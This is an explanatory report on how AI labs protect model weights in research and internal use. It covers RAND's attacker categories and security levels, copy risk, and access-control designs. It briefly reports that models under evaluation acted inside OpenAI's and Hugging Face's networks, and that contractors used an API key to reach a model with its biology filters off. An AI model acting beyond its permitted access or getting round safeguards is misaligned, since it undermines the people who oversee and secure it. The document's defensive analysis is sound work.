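# The security of research and internal-use environments at AI labs

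## What are an AI lab's internal environments, and what can be stolen from them?

An AI lab is an organisation that trains large AI models. Most people use these models through products such as ChatGPT or Claude, but the lab also runs models for itself, including stronger ones that the public has never used. Its staff study them, test them for dangerous abilities and use them to write code. A lab's research environment is the clusters, storage, tools and workstations on which it trains, studies and evaluates models. Internal deployment is the use of a model by the lab's own people and systems, before or instead of a public release. Production serving is separate and means running released models for customers.

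A lab most needs to protect its models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model. Labs also use their models heavily in their own work. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported in August 2026 that its staff use its most capable models extensively for research and engineering, and that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

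### One model's path through a lab

A large model's weights first exist in a training cluster, spread across the memory of many chips, where the training program constantly reads and changes them. The training run also relies on software that assigns chips to jobs, drivers and open-source libraries, and the engineers who start, watch and restart it.

The training program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a crash loses hours of work instead of weeks and researchers can compare the model at different stages of training. One training run therefore produces multiple saved versions of the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's published account of the model and its tests, mentions "snapshots" from various points in training, along with a "helpful only" version that has no safeguards. Late checkpoints may be worth nearly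 as much to a thief as the final file, and the policy research organisation RAND (2024) lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways attackers get at weights.

Next, testers evaluate a checkpoint by loading it onto servers and giving it questions and tasks, mostly through an inference endpoint, an address that takes prompts and returns outputs without giving access to the weights. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers also examined the activity inside the model as it worked, which requires running code alongside the weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, mentions external evaluators who test different iterations, with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes evaluations run inside a third party's environment with the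 models' cyber safeguards deliberately turned off. Even when outside testers work through an endpoint and never hold the weights, the lab's security also depends on their accounts and machines.

Then the lab opens the model to its staff. The weights sit on inference servers, and employees send prompts from a chat window, a coding tool or a program. Anthropic put Mythos Preview through a 24-hour internal review before this step, the first time it had done so, because it wanted assurance that the model would not damage internal infrastructure. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that models in internal use, and the employees who use them, often have access to training infrastructure, security controls, proprietary code and model weights.

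These steps don't always happen in this order. In a 2025 survey of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, OpenAI answered that the model was deployed broadly inside the company before outside evaluators had finished their safety tests.

If the lab decides to release the model, it copies the weights to the servers that handle customers' requests. It may offer a limited preview first. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) announced one for a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request. A lab may also let another organisation run the model on its own premises, which puts the weights outside the lab's systems. RAND lists this arrangement as one of five environments in which weights need protection. The other four are training, research on large trained models, internal deployment and the public API (the interface through which customers' programs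 reach a model).

Releasing a model does not change its weights. Fable 5.1, which is open to the public, and Mythos 5.1, which is open only to vetted users, have identical weights and differ in the safeguards Anthropic applies to them. A thief could therefore get the same weights from a research cluster as from a customer-facing server.

### How long internal use lasts

Delaney and colleagues report that GPT-4 spent roughly six months in internal use and safety testing before OpenAI launched it. They think the period has since shortened, and they cite the three weeks that outside testers had with GPT-5. The comparison is shaky because three weeks is how long one evaluator's work took. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the newsletter writer miclchen, dates that evaluator's first checkpoint to 10 July 2025 and the release to 7 August, but neither date establishes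 when OpenAI's own staff started testing. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that internal testing may have run longer.

The dates are firmer for Mythos Preview. Anthropic made an early version available to staff on 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. Its existence had already leaked by then. *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises ‘Unprecedented’ Security Concerns* (Curry, 2026) reported on 30 March that early-access customers were getting the model. When Anthropic announced the model, it gave access to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity instead of releasing it generally.

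In cases from later in 2026, internal-only use has no clear end date. Around May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows that the model was still in limited internal use on 20 July, after the company had paused and then restored access. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2", which appears to be more powerful than Mythos and which the company has no plan to release. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's description of it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". Unless Anthropic decides to release Model 2, it will be used only internally.

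The risk of theft begins before all of these dates. The evaluation organisation METR made this point in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025). A lab can take a model off its public API or stop using it internally, which ends the risks from that use. But once the weights exist, storing them carries a risk of theft, even if no one trains or runs the model again.

The delay before public release also gives thieves a reason to steal a model before it is released. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues that a foreign rival would have to steal internal models to reach the leading edge rather than follow close behind it, because waiting for a public release takes months.

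### What a thief can take

Theft of the weights is the most complete loss. According to RAND, a thief who has them needs only two more things: computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, or structural plan. In 2024, RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. By comparison, RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and by 2025 AI Frontiers was describing frontier training runs as approaching $1 billion. The thief escapes the lab's monitoring, can train away the model's refusals, and can pass on copies, and the lab cannot recall any of them. The lab's main natural advantage is the size of frontier weights, which run to terabytes.

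Unauthorized use of an endpoint gives the thief answers but not the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case that came to light in April 2026. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had obtained an API key, a credential that lets a program use a model, and ran Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open, unnoticed, for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, and no one took any weights. Closing the route ended the access, which a lab cannot do once its weights are stolen. Access can also leak by accident. AI Frontiers reports that in July 2025 a staffer at the US government's Department of Government Efficiency leaked access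 to at least 52 internal models of the AI company xAI.

Using a model at high volume can become a way of copying it. RAND's list of attacks on weights includes model distillation, in which someone with enough access to an endpoint trains a second model to imitate the first one's outputs. Distillation produces only an imitation and takes a great many queries, so it is slower and easier to notice than copying a file.

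Research knowledge is harder to define. It includes source code, training recipes, data preparation methods, experimental results, and what the researchers know. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a follow-up to RAND's work on weights, calls the valuable part "algorithmic insights". It cites a measurement that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. A rival who steals a year of such progress could in principle train an equally good model with about a third of the computing power.

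A thief can apply a stolen method to every later model, but only with chips, data and skilled engineers. Without them, the thief can do little with a training recipe except sell it, whereas a stolen model is useful as soon as it runs. Some methods also lose their value within weeks, once other labs find them independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that certain insights are in some respects more valuable than any single model. That seems right for a state or company with large computing clusters, but for a criminal group the weights are surely more valuable.

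Knowledge can also leak in a few sentences at a party, which no limit on file transfers will prevent. According to AI Frontiers, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and obtained information about how its researchers design models. Access to weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note.

### The attackers, and the levels of defence

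RAND sorts attackers into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, based on the budget and capabilities of their operations. For each category it defines a security level, SL1 to SL5, which is the protection a system needs to withstand that kind of operation.

| Attacker category | Typical attackers | Rough scale of one operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
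| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | SL3 |
| OC4 | Many intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | SL4 |
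| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion, plus state infrastructure built over decades | SL5 |

An insider is someone within the organisation who has legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor. RAND treats outsiders who pose as insiders, or who break into employees' devices, as a separate group, though it expects defences against insiders to reduce the risk from this group too. RAND puts disgruntled researchers in the same row as crime syndicates because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap. The OC4 row covers routine operations by the leading cyber powers, each of which RAND believes can mount more than 100 a year.

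RAND's claims are weaker for the higher security levels in the table. An SL1 system "can likely thwart amateur attempts". An SL4 system likely stops *most* standard operations by leading states. For SL5, RAND says only that one could plausibly claim it stops most of their top-priority operations. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community.

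Underneath the levels lies a catalogue of 38 attack vectors, or routes by which an attacker could get closer to the weights. RAND groups them into nine categories:

- running unauthorized code (4 vectors)
- compromising existing credentials, such as passwords (4)
- undermining the access control system (4)
- bypassing the main security system altogether (3)
- attacks specific to AI, including distillation (5)
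- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps (3)
- physical access, from planted devices up to military takeover (7)
- supply-chain attacks, through software, equipment or vendors that the lab trusts (3)
- human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion or placing a job candidate (5)

RAND interviewed 32 experts and used their judgments to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each of 38 attack vectors is for each category of attacker. Eight vectors were rated likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for states. The scores assume an attack on an average technology company with only SL1 protection, so they rank the threats but don't measure any particular lab's exposure. The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers but disagreed about states, and most considered the AI-specific vectors very uncertain. They agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk and deserved significant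 effort.

The levels build on one another, and strength against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. A lab with excellent network security can still lose its weights through a bribed engineer or a forgotten copy. Labs have begun to use the scale in public. AI Frontiers reports that Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 said the model had "been aligned with RAND SL2". SL2 is the level for defending against opportunistic attacks by professional hackers. RAND notes that the SL2 threat model leaves out insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

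## Are weights in research use less protected than weights serving the public?

A lab can hold the same weights in a research cluster and on the servers that handle customer requests, so the question is which environment protects them less. The research copy is probably easier to steal for a dishonest employee, or for a hacker who has taken over an employee's account. For an outsider with only an internet connection, the difference is much less clear, and the customer-facing copy may be easier to steal. No lab appears to have published figures that would settle the question, and RAND's feasibility scores don't distinguish between research and customer-facing clusters.

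### The case that research copies are weaker

Most of the case that weights are less protected in research use follows from the fact that research staff do different work every week, while a serving system does the same job all day. The contrasts below are typical and don't describe any particular lab.

| Feature | Research use | Production serving |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Changes from week to week | The same job on every server |
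| Software | Experimental tools and new libraries | A reviewed set that changes on a schedule |
| Copies and variants | Many checkpoints and modified versions, some of them temporary | A few approved versions, repeated on many servers |
| Contact with the weights | Staff run their own code alongside the weights | Customers send prompts and get outputs |
| Reasons for exceptions | To keep experiments moving | To keep the service online |

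Servers that run a fixed workload are easier to monitor than research machines. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, labs should use automated anomaly detection, which flags departures from normal activity, and often check machines against a "gold image", a reference copy of how each machine should be set up. Both are practical on a thousand near-identical inference servers, where a terabyte sent to a new address would always look suspicious. But a researcher may move a checkpoint of that size to a new machine as part of ordinary work, and the reference copy goes out of date whenever a team changes its setup.

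Research software is also less established. At SL3, RAND wants code that accesses the weights to rely on as little outside code as possible, and only on code that is well established, but researchers often want to use newly released libraries. RAND's examples of weaknesses in machine-learning software include critical flaws in MLflow, a tool for tracking experiments, and a 2024 attack campaign against Ray, which spreads computing jobs over many machines. Software for serving models has weaknesses too, such as the flaws RAND cites in TorchServe, so the difference is only one of degree.

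RAND also warns about extra copies of the weights, including backups, local copies made by research teams, checkpoints left over from training, and forgotten "temporary" copies. A security team can't protect copies it doesn't know about. In one of RAND's examples, from outside AI, attackers exploited a less secure nonproduction environment where Uber kept backups of user data. Even at SL2, RAND asks labs either to block unapproved copies of the weights or to search the network for them regularly.

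Many of these copies are slightly different models. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, lists the kinds of internal model a lab should inventory. Some exist only for internal work, such as monitoring other models. Others are helpful-only versions, versions with extra training in cybersecurity or biology, or "model organisms", which researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. According to the essay, a lab may never test some small derivatives for dangerous capabilities, and without those tests nothing triggers stronger security for them. Outsiders also can't count the variants. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for example, apparently groups them under the parent model's name.

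The variants differ a lot in value. A helpful-only version saves a thief the work of removing the refusals, while a model trained to cheat on its tasks is of little use to a rival company.

Direct access to the weights probably matters most. Customers receive only a model's outputs, but a researcher who fine-tunes the model (trains it further on new data) or records its internal activity runs a program where the weights are, and a program that can read the weights may also be able to copy them. AI models produce more and more of these programs, and they can themselves misbehave. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a security incident in which models under evaluation had acted inside its network and that of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

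RAND thinks most uses of the weights don't need free read access to the whole file. At SL3, it recommends that authorized staff access the weights only through software that makes copying hard. Production serving already has a similar restriction because the product is a narrow interface. In a research environment, someone has to build that interface and refuse colleagues who want to bypass it.

The evidence on exceptions to security rules is thin, and it is hard to say whether research or production environments are worse in this respect. RAND's experts disagreed most about the high-level measures that would most reduce productivity and collaboration, which suggests that researchers would press for exemptions from them. But production teams get exemptions too. RAND's SL2 benchmark allows 21 days to install security updates on production systems, compared with 7 days on personal devices,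 and its SL1 benchmark allows extra time for systems that can't easily be taken offline. Experts also told RAND about "break glass" accounts, which let a few people in operations or legal departments bypass the usual defences in an emergency.

### What extra copies do to the odds

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a thief has a 1% chance each year of getting any given copy of the weights, and that what happens to one copy has no bearing on the others. One copy survives the year with probability 0.99. All *n* copies survive with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of losing at least one is

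1 − (1 − 0.01)^*n*

For 5 copies, this comes to 4.9%. For 50 copies, it is 39.5%. The thief needs only one of them.

The 1% is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure, but the formula is still useful for seeing which habits matter. If a lab keeps each of its 50 copies for one month instead of a year, and the risk builds up evenly over time, the chance falls to about 4.1%, which is lower than for 5 copies kept all year. One poorly guarded copy can also add more risk than all the others combined. With 49 well-guarded copies at 0.1% each and one forgotten copy at 20%, the total is 23.8%, most of it from the forgotten copy.

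The weakest assumption is that each copy's risk of theft is independent of the others'. In practice, the same few administrators look after many copies, and the same credentials open many machines. In the extreme case, one administrator's account is the only way to reach any of the 50 copies. If the thief has a 1% chance of taking over that account, the lab has a 1% chance of losing anything, the same as with a single copy, but it would lose all 50. In a middle case, where about half of each copy's 1% risk comes from the shared account and half from its own weaknesses, the chance of losing at least one copy is about 23%.

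This arithmetic makes sharing credentials look like a safety measure only because it treats the 1% as fixed. The figure rises with every extra machine on which an administrator logs in, because a thief might steal the administrator's credentials from any of them. RAND describes how attackers broke into a poorly protected test server at the Sands casino company, extracted a senior systems engineer's credentials, and used them to compromise the rest of the network. A neglected research machine could similarly endanger the production copies if the same credentials open both.

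Counting copies is also a misleading way to compare the two environments. Production may well hold more copies than research, because a popular model has to run on many servers. But those servers are nearly identical and managed together, so a software flaw in one is usually present in all of them, and one fix repairs them all. For most remote attacks, the risk is therefore closer to that of a handful of copies. Fifty research copies on differently configured machines come closer to the fifty separate chances in the formula. Each new data centre does add to the risk of bribery and physical theft, because it has its own guards, technicians and suppliers.

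### The case that production is the easier target

Delaney and colleagues take the opposite view in a footnote, writing that stealing an internally deployed model is "likely no easier (and possibly harder)" than stealing a public one. They give no reasons for this claim, but use it to exclude outside attackers from their guide, except those working with an insider. Insiders are one of the guide's two main threats, so the footnote doesn't contradict the argument that research copies are more exposed to a lab's own staff.

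In principle, a lab could isolate an unreleased model more fully than one that serves the public. Anyone can open an account with a public service and start probing it, and the lab can't disconnect the service without losing its customers. RAND notes that the need to keep models available online limits how far a lab can isolate them. Its SL5 benchmark would keep weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, but makes an exception for production use, and RAND says that serving models at SL5 needs more research and development.

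Serving also puts copies of the weights in more places, because labs run popular models in many data centres and often through several cloud companies. Anthropic, for example, sells access to Claude directly and through Amazon's and Google's clouds.

Some attacks also depend on being able to query the model. Townsend (2026) reported in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* on a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses long conversations so that a model can continue them. The flaw let researchers move reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before it answers, from one model to another, which could make it cheaper to train an imitation. However, the flaw did not expose any weights, and an imitation is a less serious loss than the weights themselves.

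Serving systems are exposed to the internet, but the exposed part handles prompts and outputs, and an attacker who breaks into it must still get further into the system to reach the weights. Research environments are also exposed, through staff who read email, browse the web and install software. RAND recounts that the breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years. The attacker then captured the employee's password and used it to reach sensitive company material.

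The LastPass case also shows a problem with the footnote's division between outsiders and insiders. Someone who steals an engineer's login is still an outsider, but has whatever access the engineer had. RAND's long list of cases suggests that stolen logins are a common way in. If so, a good share of "outside" attacks will be able to exploit the weaknesses of research use.

The isolation argument holds for a checkpoint in storage that nobody needs this month. It is much weaker for a model that staff use every day to write code, because the servers running it must accept connections from everyone who uses it. Labs value their unreleased models largely for this kind of work, so the best-isolated copies are likely to be the ones they use least.

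Research machines can run on outside clouds too. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two attacks in one month on Fireworks, a company that provides AI systems to other businesses. In the first, a criminal group took account and billing information and secrets, the digital keys that let users and programs connect. In the second, attackers compromised an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines, then ran an unauthorized program on those machines and accessed internal data, datasets and "other AI-related data". The case shows that attackers can reach research machines through a supplier, but it can't show how often such machines are breached first, because Fireworks did not mention weights and is a much smaller target than a frontier lab.

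Delaney and colleagues are probably right about attackers who come through the public service, and about internal models that a lab keeps tightly isolated. The argument that research weights are less protected looks stronger for attackers who start with a staff account or a foothold on a staff machine.

How easily a model can be stolen is also separate from why a thief would want it. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, call internal systems a "prime target for theft" and judge the industry's security likely insufficient against sophisticated attackers, including states. Oscar Delaney is an author of both works, and the two positions are compatible. Even if released and unreleased models are equally hard to steal, unreleased models will be stolen more often if thieves try to steal them more often.

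*Closing the AI Security Gap* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It recommends that riskier internal models get stronger protection by default than a lab's best public model, at least roughly enough to stop routine operations by leading state groups (OC4). The argument is based on how much harm a stolen internal model could do, especially one without safeguards, and does not depend on such a model being easier to steal.

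The same essay puts the leading labs at roughly SL3 today. That estimate covers whole companies, so it is weak evidence about any particular research cluster. If every environment inside the labs met SL3, the gap between research and production would be fairly small, because SL3 already calls for copy-resistant interfaces, central storage of weights and an insider-threat programme.

### Known thefts, and what silence can show

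Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, that they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. There seems to have been no confirmed case since.

In 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked beyond recovery. One was LLaMA, which Meta had been sharing with approved researchers when a copy appeared online in March 2023. The other was a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both models leaked after the developer had shared them with someone else, so neither leak is much evidence about the security of research clusters or production servers.

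In the best-known intrusion at a frontier lab, a hacker breached OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and gained access to research knowledge. The New York Times broke the story in July 2024 and reported that the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI had told its staff about the breach in April 2023 but decided not to tell the public. US prosecutors have separately brought cases against employees accused of taking AI research files.

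Anthropic's lapses in 2026 also happened outside the systems that serve its models to the public. In March, a misconfigured content system on its website revealed information about Mythos Preview early, and later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its coding tool. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that in April an unauthorized group of users reached Mythos Preview through a third-party contractor's access. No weights were lost in any of these incidents.

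Criminals seem to be making money without stealing weights. Greig cites Google's security researchers on "LLMjacking", in which attackers take over a company's access to AI models and resell it. Some victims have faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day. For a gang that wants cheap use of a strong model, hijacking access is much easier than stealing a multi-terabyte file and finding the chips to run it. So the absence of known weight thefts by criminals may partly reflect a lack of interest, which could change.

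A lack of public reports is weaker evidence against theft by states than against leaks onto the internet, which are easy to notice. A government that copied a lab's weights would have every reason to keep quiet, and the victim might not know about the theft or might not disclose it. RAND reports that most advanced, persistent intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

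The lack of disclosed thefts rules out little, as a rough calculation with invented inputs shows. Suppose five labs each went three years without a disclosed theft, for a total of fifteen lab-years. If every theft became public, a yearly risk of 20% per lab would be hard to believe, because it would produce a record this clean only 3.5% of the time. A yearly risk of 5% would produce one 46% of the time, so even perfect disclosure could not exclude it. If only one theft in ten became public, there would be about a 21% chance of hearing nothing even if every lab lost its weights every year. Nobody knows the real share, and the result depends heavily on the inputs. If one theft in two became public, that 21% would fall to about 0.003%.

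No theft of frontier weights has been confirmed from either research or production environments. This is evidence that thieves aren't often taking these weights and posting or openly selling them, but it can't show which environment is less protected.

Outsiders have no good way to check further. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information and publicly available products. They propose independent audits of information security and internal deployment, with four levels of assurance, but say the top two levels are not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

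## Who inside a lab can reach the weights?

Research copies of the weights look most exposed to attackers who start with a staff account, and what those attackers can do depends on the account's permissions. Almost everyone at a lab can send prompts to its models, but far fewer people can copy the weight files. The table ranks these two kinds of access and several in between, roughly from least to most powerful.

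| Kind of access | Who typically needs it | What a stolen account yields |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model | Most staff, some contractors and outside testers | Answers, until the lab closes the account |
| Fine-tuning through a service | Researchers and evaluators who need modified versions | A modified model that runs only on the lab's servers |
| Running code on machines that hold the weights | Interpretability researchers, training and performance engineers | Often the full weights, unless the lab limits what the code can send out |
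| Reading the weight files | Staff who move checkpoints between clusters or set up new servers | The full weights |
| Administering the systems that control access | Cloud, login and security engineers | The power to grant any of the other kinds, and perhaps to alter the logs |

Delaney and colleagues use a shorter scale, which separates inference (getting outputs from the model), fine-tuning and access to the weights. The contractors who obtained an Anthropic API key in 2026 had only inference access. This let them use Mythos Preview, but The Next Web reported that they took no weights.

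A fine-tuning service trains a modified copy of the model on examples that a researcher uploads, then lets the researcher query that copy through an endpoint instead of downloading its weights. A thief might use the service to train away the model's refusals, but would still need the lab's servers to run the result. Such a service is harder to build safely than it sounds. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight on request, which someone could call repeatedly to collect them all.

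In practice, there may be little difference between being able to run code next to the weights and being able to read the files. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model), give full access to the weights. A lab can separate the two by limiting how much output the code can return. RAND suggests a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte of output for each approved researcher. At that rate, a thief with one stolen account would need about 83 years to extract a one-terabyte model. RAND advises labs to assume that a thief might need only a tenth of the data or less, and extracting a tenth would take about eight years.

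### Accounts outside the list of approved researchers

Even if a lab authorizes only a few researchers to open its weight files, many more people may be able to reach them.

An administrator who runs the login system may have no permission to open a weight file, but can often add an account to a group that has it, or change the rule about who must approve a request. RAND's SL3 benchmark therefore calls for multi-party authorization, which requires more than one person to approve a sensitive action. At least two people must approve any update to sensitive code, and RAND calls it critical that nobody can bypass the rule by forcing a change through or opening the files by another path.

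Confidential computing uses hardware to limit administrators' access to data, keeping it encrypted and sealed off from them while a chip processes it. But the lab must still trust the people who set up the hardware and approve the code it runs, as Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's report, pointed out in the podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

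Build systems, the automated pipelines that turn engineers' code into running software and install it on servers, are easier to overlook. A build system holds credentials for those servers, and someone who can change what it runs may be able to use them. Nevo described what an attacker can gain from this sort of trust, using the example of the SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019. A group with suspected backing from Russian foreign intelligence took over the mechanism that delivered SolarWinds' software updates. About 18,000 organisations downloaded the tampered updates, and the attackers chose more than 200 of them for further intrusion, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. The attackers didn't need a login at any of these organisations because the organisations' computers already trusted the updates, much as a lab's servers trust its build system.

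Service accounts belong to programs instead of people. A training run has to save checkpoints for weeks, and an inference server has to reload the weights whenever it restarts, without waiting for a person to approve it. Labs therefore tend to give these accounts standing access, which lasts until someone revokes it. Programs also can't touch a physical security key, so they usually prove their identity with a stored secret, which programmers sometimes leave in their code. RAND cites a 2023 search of PyPI, the public library of Python software, that found 57 working keys to accounts on Amazon's cloud.

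Suppose a lab lists 20 researchers who may read the weight files. If 10 administrators could add themselves to that list, and 30 engineers could alter software that runs with access to the weights, then 60 people could reach the weights, plus anyone who obtains a service account's secret. Multi-party authorization reduces how many of these people could act alone, but not the total number who could reach the weights.

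### The access system OpenAI described in 2024

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes in some detail how the company tried to manage access to its model weights. It covers OpenAI's research supercomputers as of June 2024, and OpenAI said then that the design would change.

OpenAI built a service called AccessManager to handle access requests. Permissions were grouped into named bundles called roles. Each role had its own policy on who could approve it, which could be strict or loose depending on what the role gave access to. Access to storage that held model weights needed approval from more than one person. Permissions for sensitive resources also expired after a set time unless the employee renewed them.

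The company used GPT-4 to help staff choose access roles. When an employee searched for a resource, the model suggested roles that would grant access to it. The company wanted to steer people away from broad roles that gave them more access than they needed. The employee had to check the suggestion, and if the role required approval, the approvers had to check it too.

OpenAI also restricted who could create, view or start the build pipelines that managed its infrastructure, because those pipelines could reach stored secrets. At least two people had to approve code before deployment. Automated checks then compared each infrastructure change with the expected configuration, usually several times a day.

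OpenAI wrote that research sometimes requires rapid changes to infrastructure, and that in some cases it was "vital to allow exceptions with appropriate compensating controls". A compensating control is a safeguard that makes up for one the lab has waived. OpenAI gave no examples, but a team that needed to skip the normal approvals might work on an isolated machine with extra logging. The danger is that exceptions outlast the work that justified them. In May 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining security tasks.

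OpenAI did not say how many approvers a request needed, how long a permission lasted or how often it made exceptions, and the strength of the system depends on those details. If a teammate approves requests without reading them and each permission lasts 90 days, the system is not much more secure than standing access.

The system did not eliminate standing access from OpenAI's research environments either. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published in August 2026 after the security incident involving Hugging Face, lists reducing "standing privileges" and removing potentially vulnerable shared services among the company's recent changes. OpenAI did not specify whether people or programs had held the privileges, or whether any of them gave access to weight storage. The 2024 post promised expiring access only for sensitive resources, so the two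 accounts don't conflict.

### One request under two systems

For example, expiry and approval would affect a researcher's request to load one checkpoint for two days to record the model's internal activity.

A researcher with standing access doesn't need to ask anyone before she loads a checkpoint. Her account received permission to read her team's checkpoints when she joined, perhaps a year ago. If she runs a two-day job that uses one checkpoint, then after the job ends she can still read that checkpoint and every other one the team has stored.

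Under time-limited access with two approvers, the same experiment takes more steps:

1. She finds the checkpoint in the access system and asks for permission to read that checkpoint only, for 48 hours.
2. She writes a short reason and confirms her identity with a physical security key.
3. Two colleagues, such as the person responsible for the model and a security engineer, check that the experiment is real and that it needs this checkpoint.
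4. The system grants the permission and records the request and both approvals.
5. She runs the experiment.
6. After 48 hours the permission ends. If the job is late, she has to ask again.

The search and the expiring permission in the example resemble AccessManager. The security key and the written reason come from the "two-party control" that Anthropic described in its May 2025 report. That control also has an automatic time limit, but it requires only one other person to approve.

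Suppose a thief takes her laptop while it is unlocked and logged in, but her security key is in her pocket. Anthropic includes physical theft of devices among the attacks it plans for.

With standing access, the thief can immediately read every checkpoint the employee has permission to read, on any day. The thief must still get terabytes out of the lab's network, but the access system will not help prevent that. The thief loses access when the employee reports the theft and the lab shuts off the laptop, which is why RAND wants reporting a lost device to be easy and free of blame.

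With time-limited access, what the thief can do depends on whether the researcher's 48-hour window is open. During the window, the thief can do anything the researcher could do with that one checkpoint. Outside it, the laptop can't open any weights. The thief would have to file a new request, which requires the key, and then persuade two people who may well walk over to the researcher's desk to ask about it. If the researcher runs ten such experiments a year, her account can reach weights on 20 days out of 365, or about 5% of the time.

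That 5% is a good guide to the risk from a thief who steals a laptop on a random day and has a few hours before the owner notices, but it understates the risk from an intruder who has secretly taken over the laptop and can wait for the next approved experiment. Many people also leave a small security key plugged into their computer, so a thief who takes the laptop gets the key too, and the two approvers are then the only remaining safeguard.

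Expiry also doesn't delete copies that the experiment made while the permission was valid, so the lab has to find and remove them separately. Nor does it protect the code, notes and messages stored on the laptop. An intruder could also tamper with the researcher's experiment code and let her run it later with a valid permission. The approvers might carefully check her reason for the experiment without ever looking at the code.

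### How many people have access

Few solid numbers exist. Nevo said in August 2024 that "hundreds of people" had access to the weights even at the labs he thought took security most seriously. He did not name the labs or break down the figure, which is now more than two years old.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, commits the company to multi-party approval and detailed logging for unreleased weights. It also limits interfaces to the weights to authorized personnel and requires regular reviews of who has access, but OpenAI hasn't published how many people do. Anthropic's description of two-party control doesn't give a number either. The same report states that 5.2% of employees worked in security or related roles, but that measures the effort put into security rather than access to the weights, and some of those employees are presumably administrators who need monitoring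 themselves. Google has described Gemini 2.5 as aligned with RAND's SL2, which doesn't imply any particular headcount because RAND's numerical limits on access start at SL3.

The SL3 limits are 100 people for running their own code with restricted output, 50 for direct access on an isolated network and 20 for making copies. If the groups didn't overlap, 170 people could have some form of access beyond prompting or a fine-tuning service, so a lab could meet SL3 without keeping the list very short. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about the right number. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless labs cut access aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

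In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo argued for giving fewer employees access to the weights. If 50 employees have full access, and the chief executive is 98% confident that each of them would not steal the weights, the chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The chance that at least one would steal the weights is therefore about 64%. Nevo doubts that any chief executive has 50 employees they could trust even that much.

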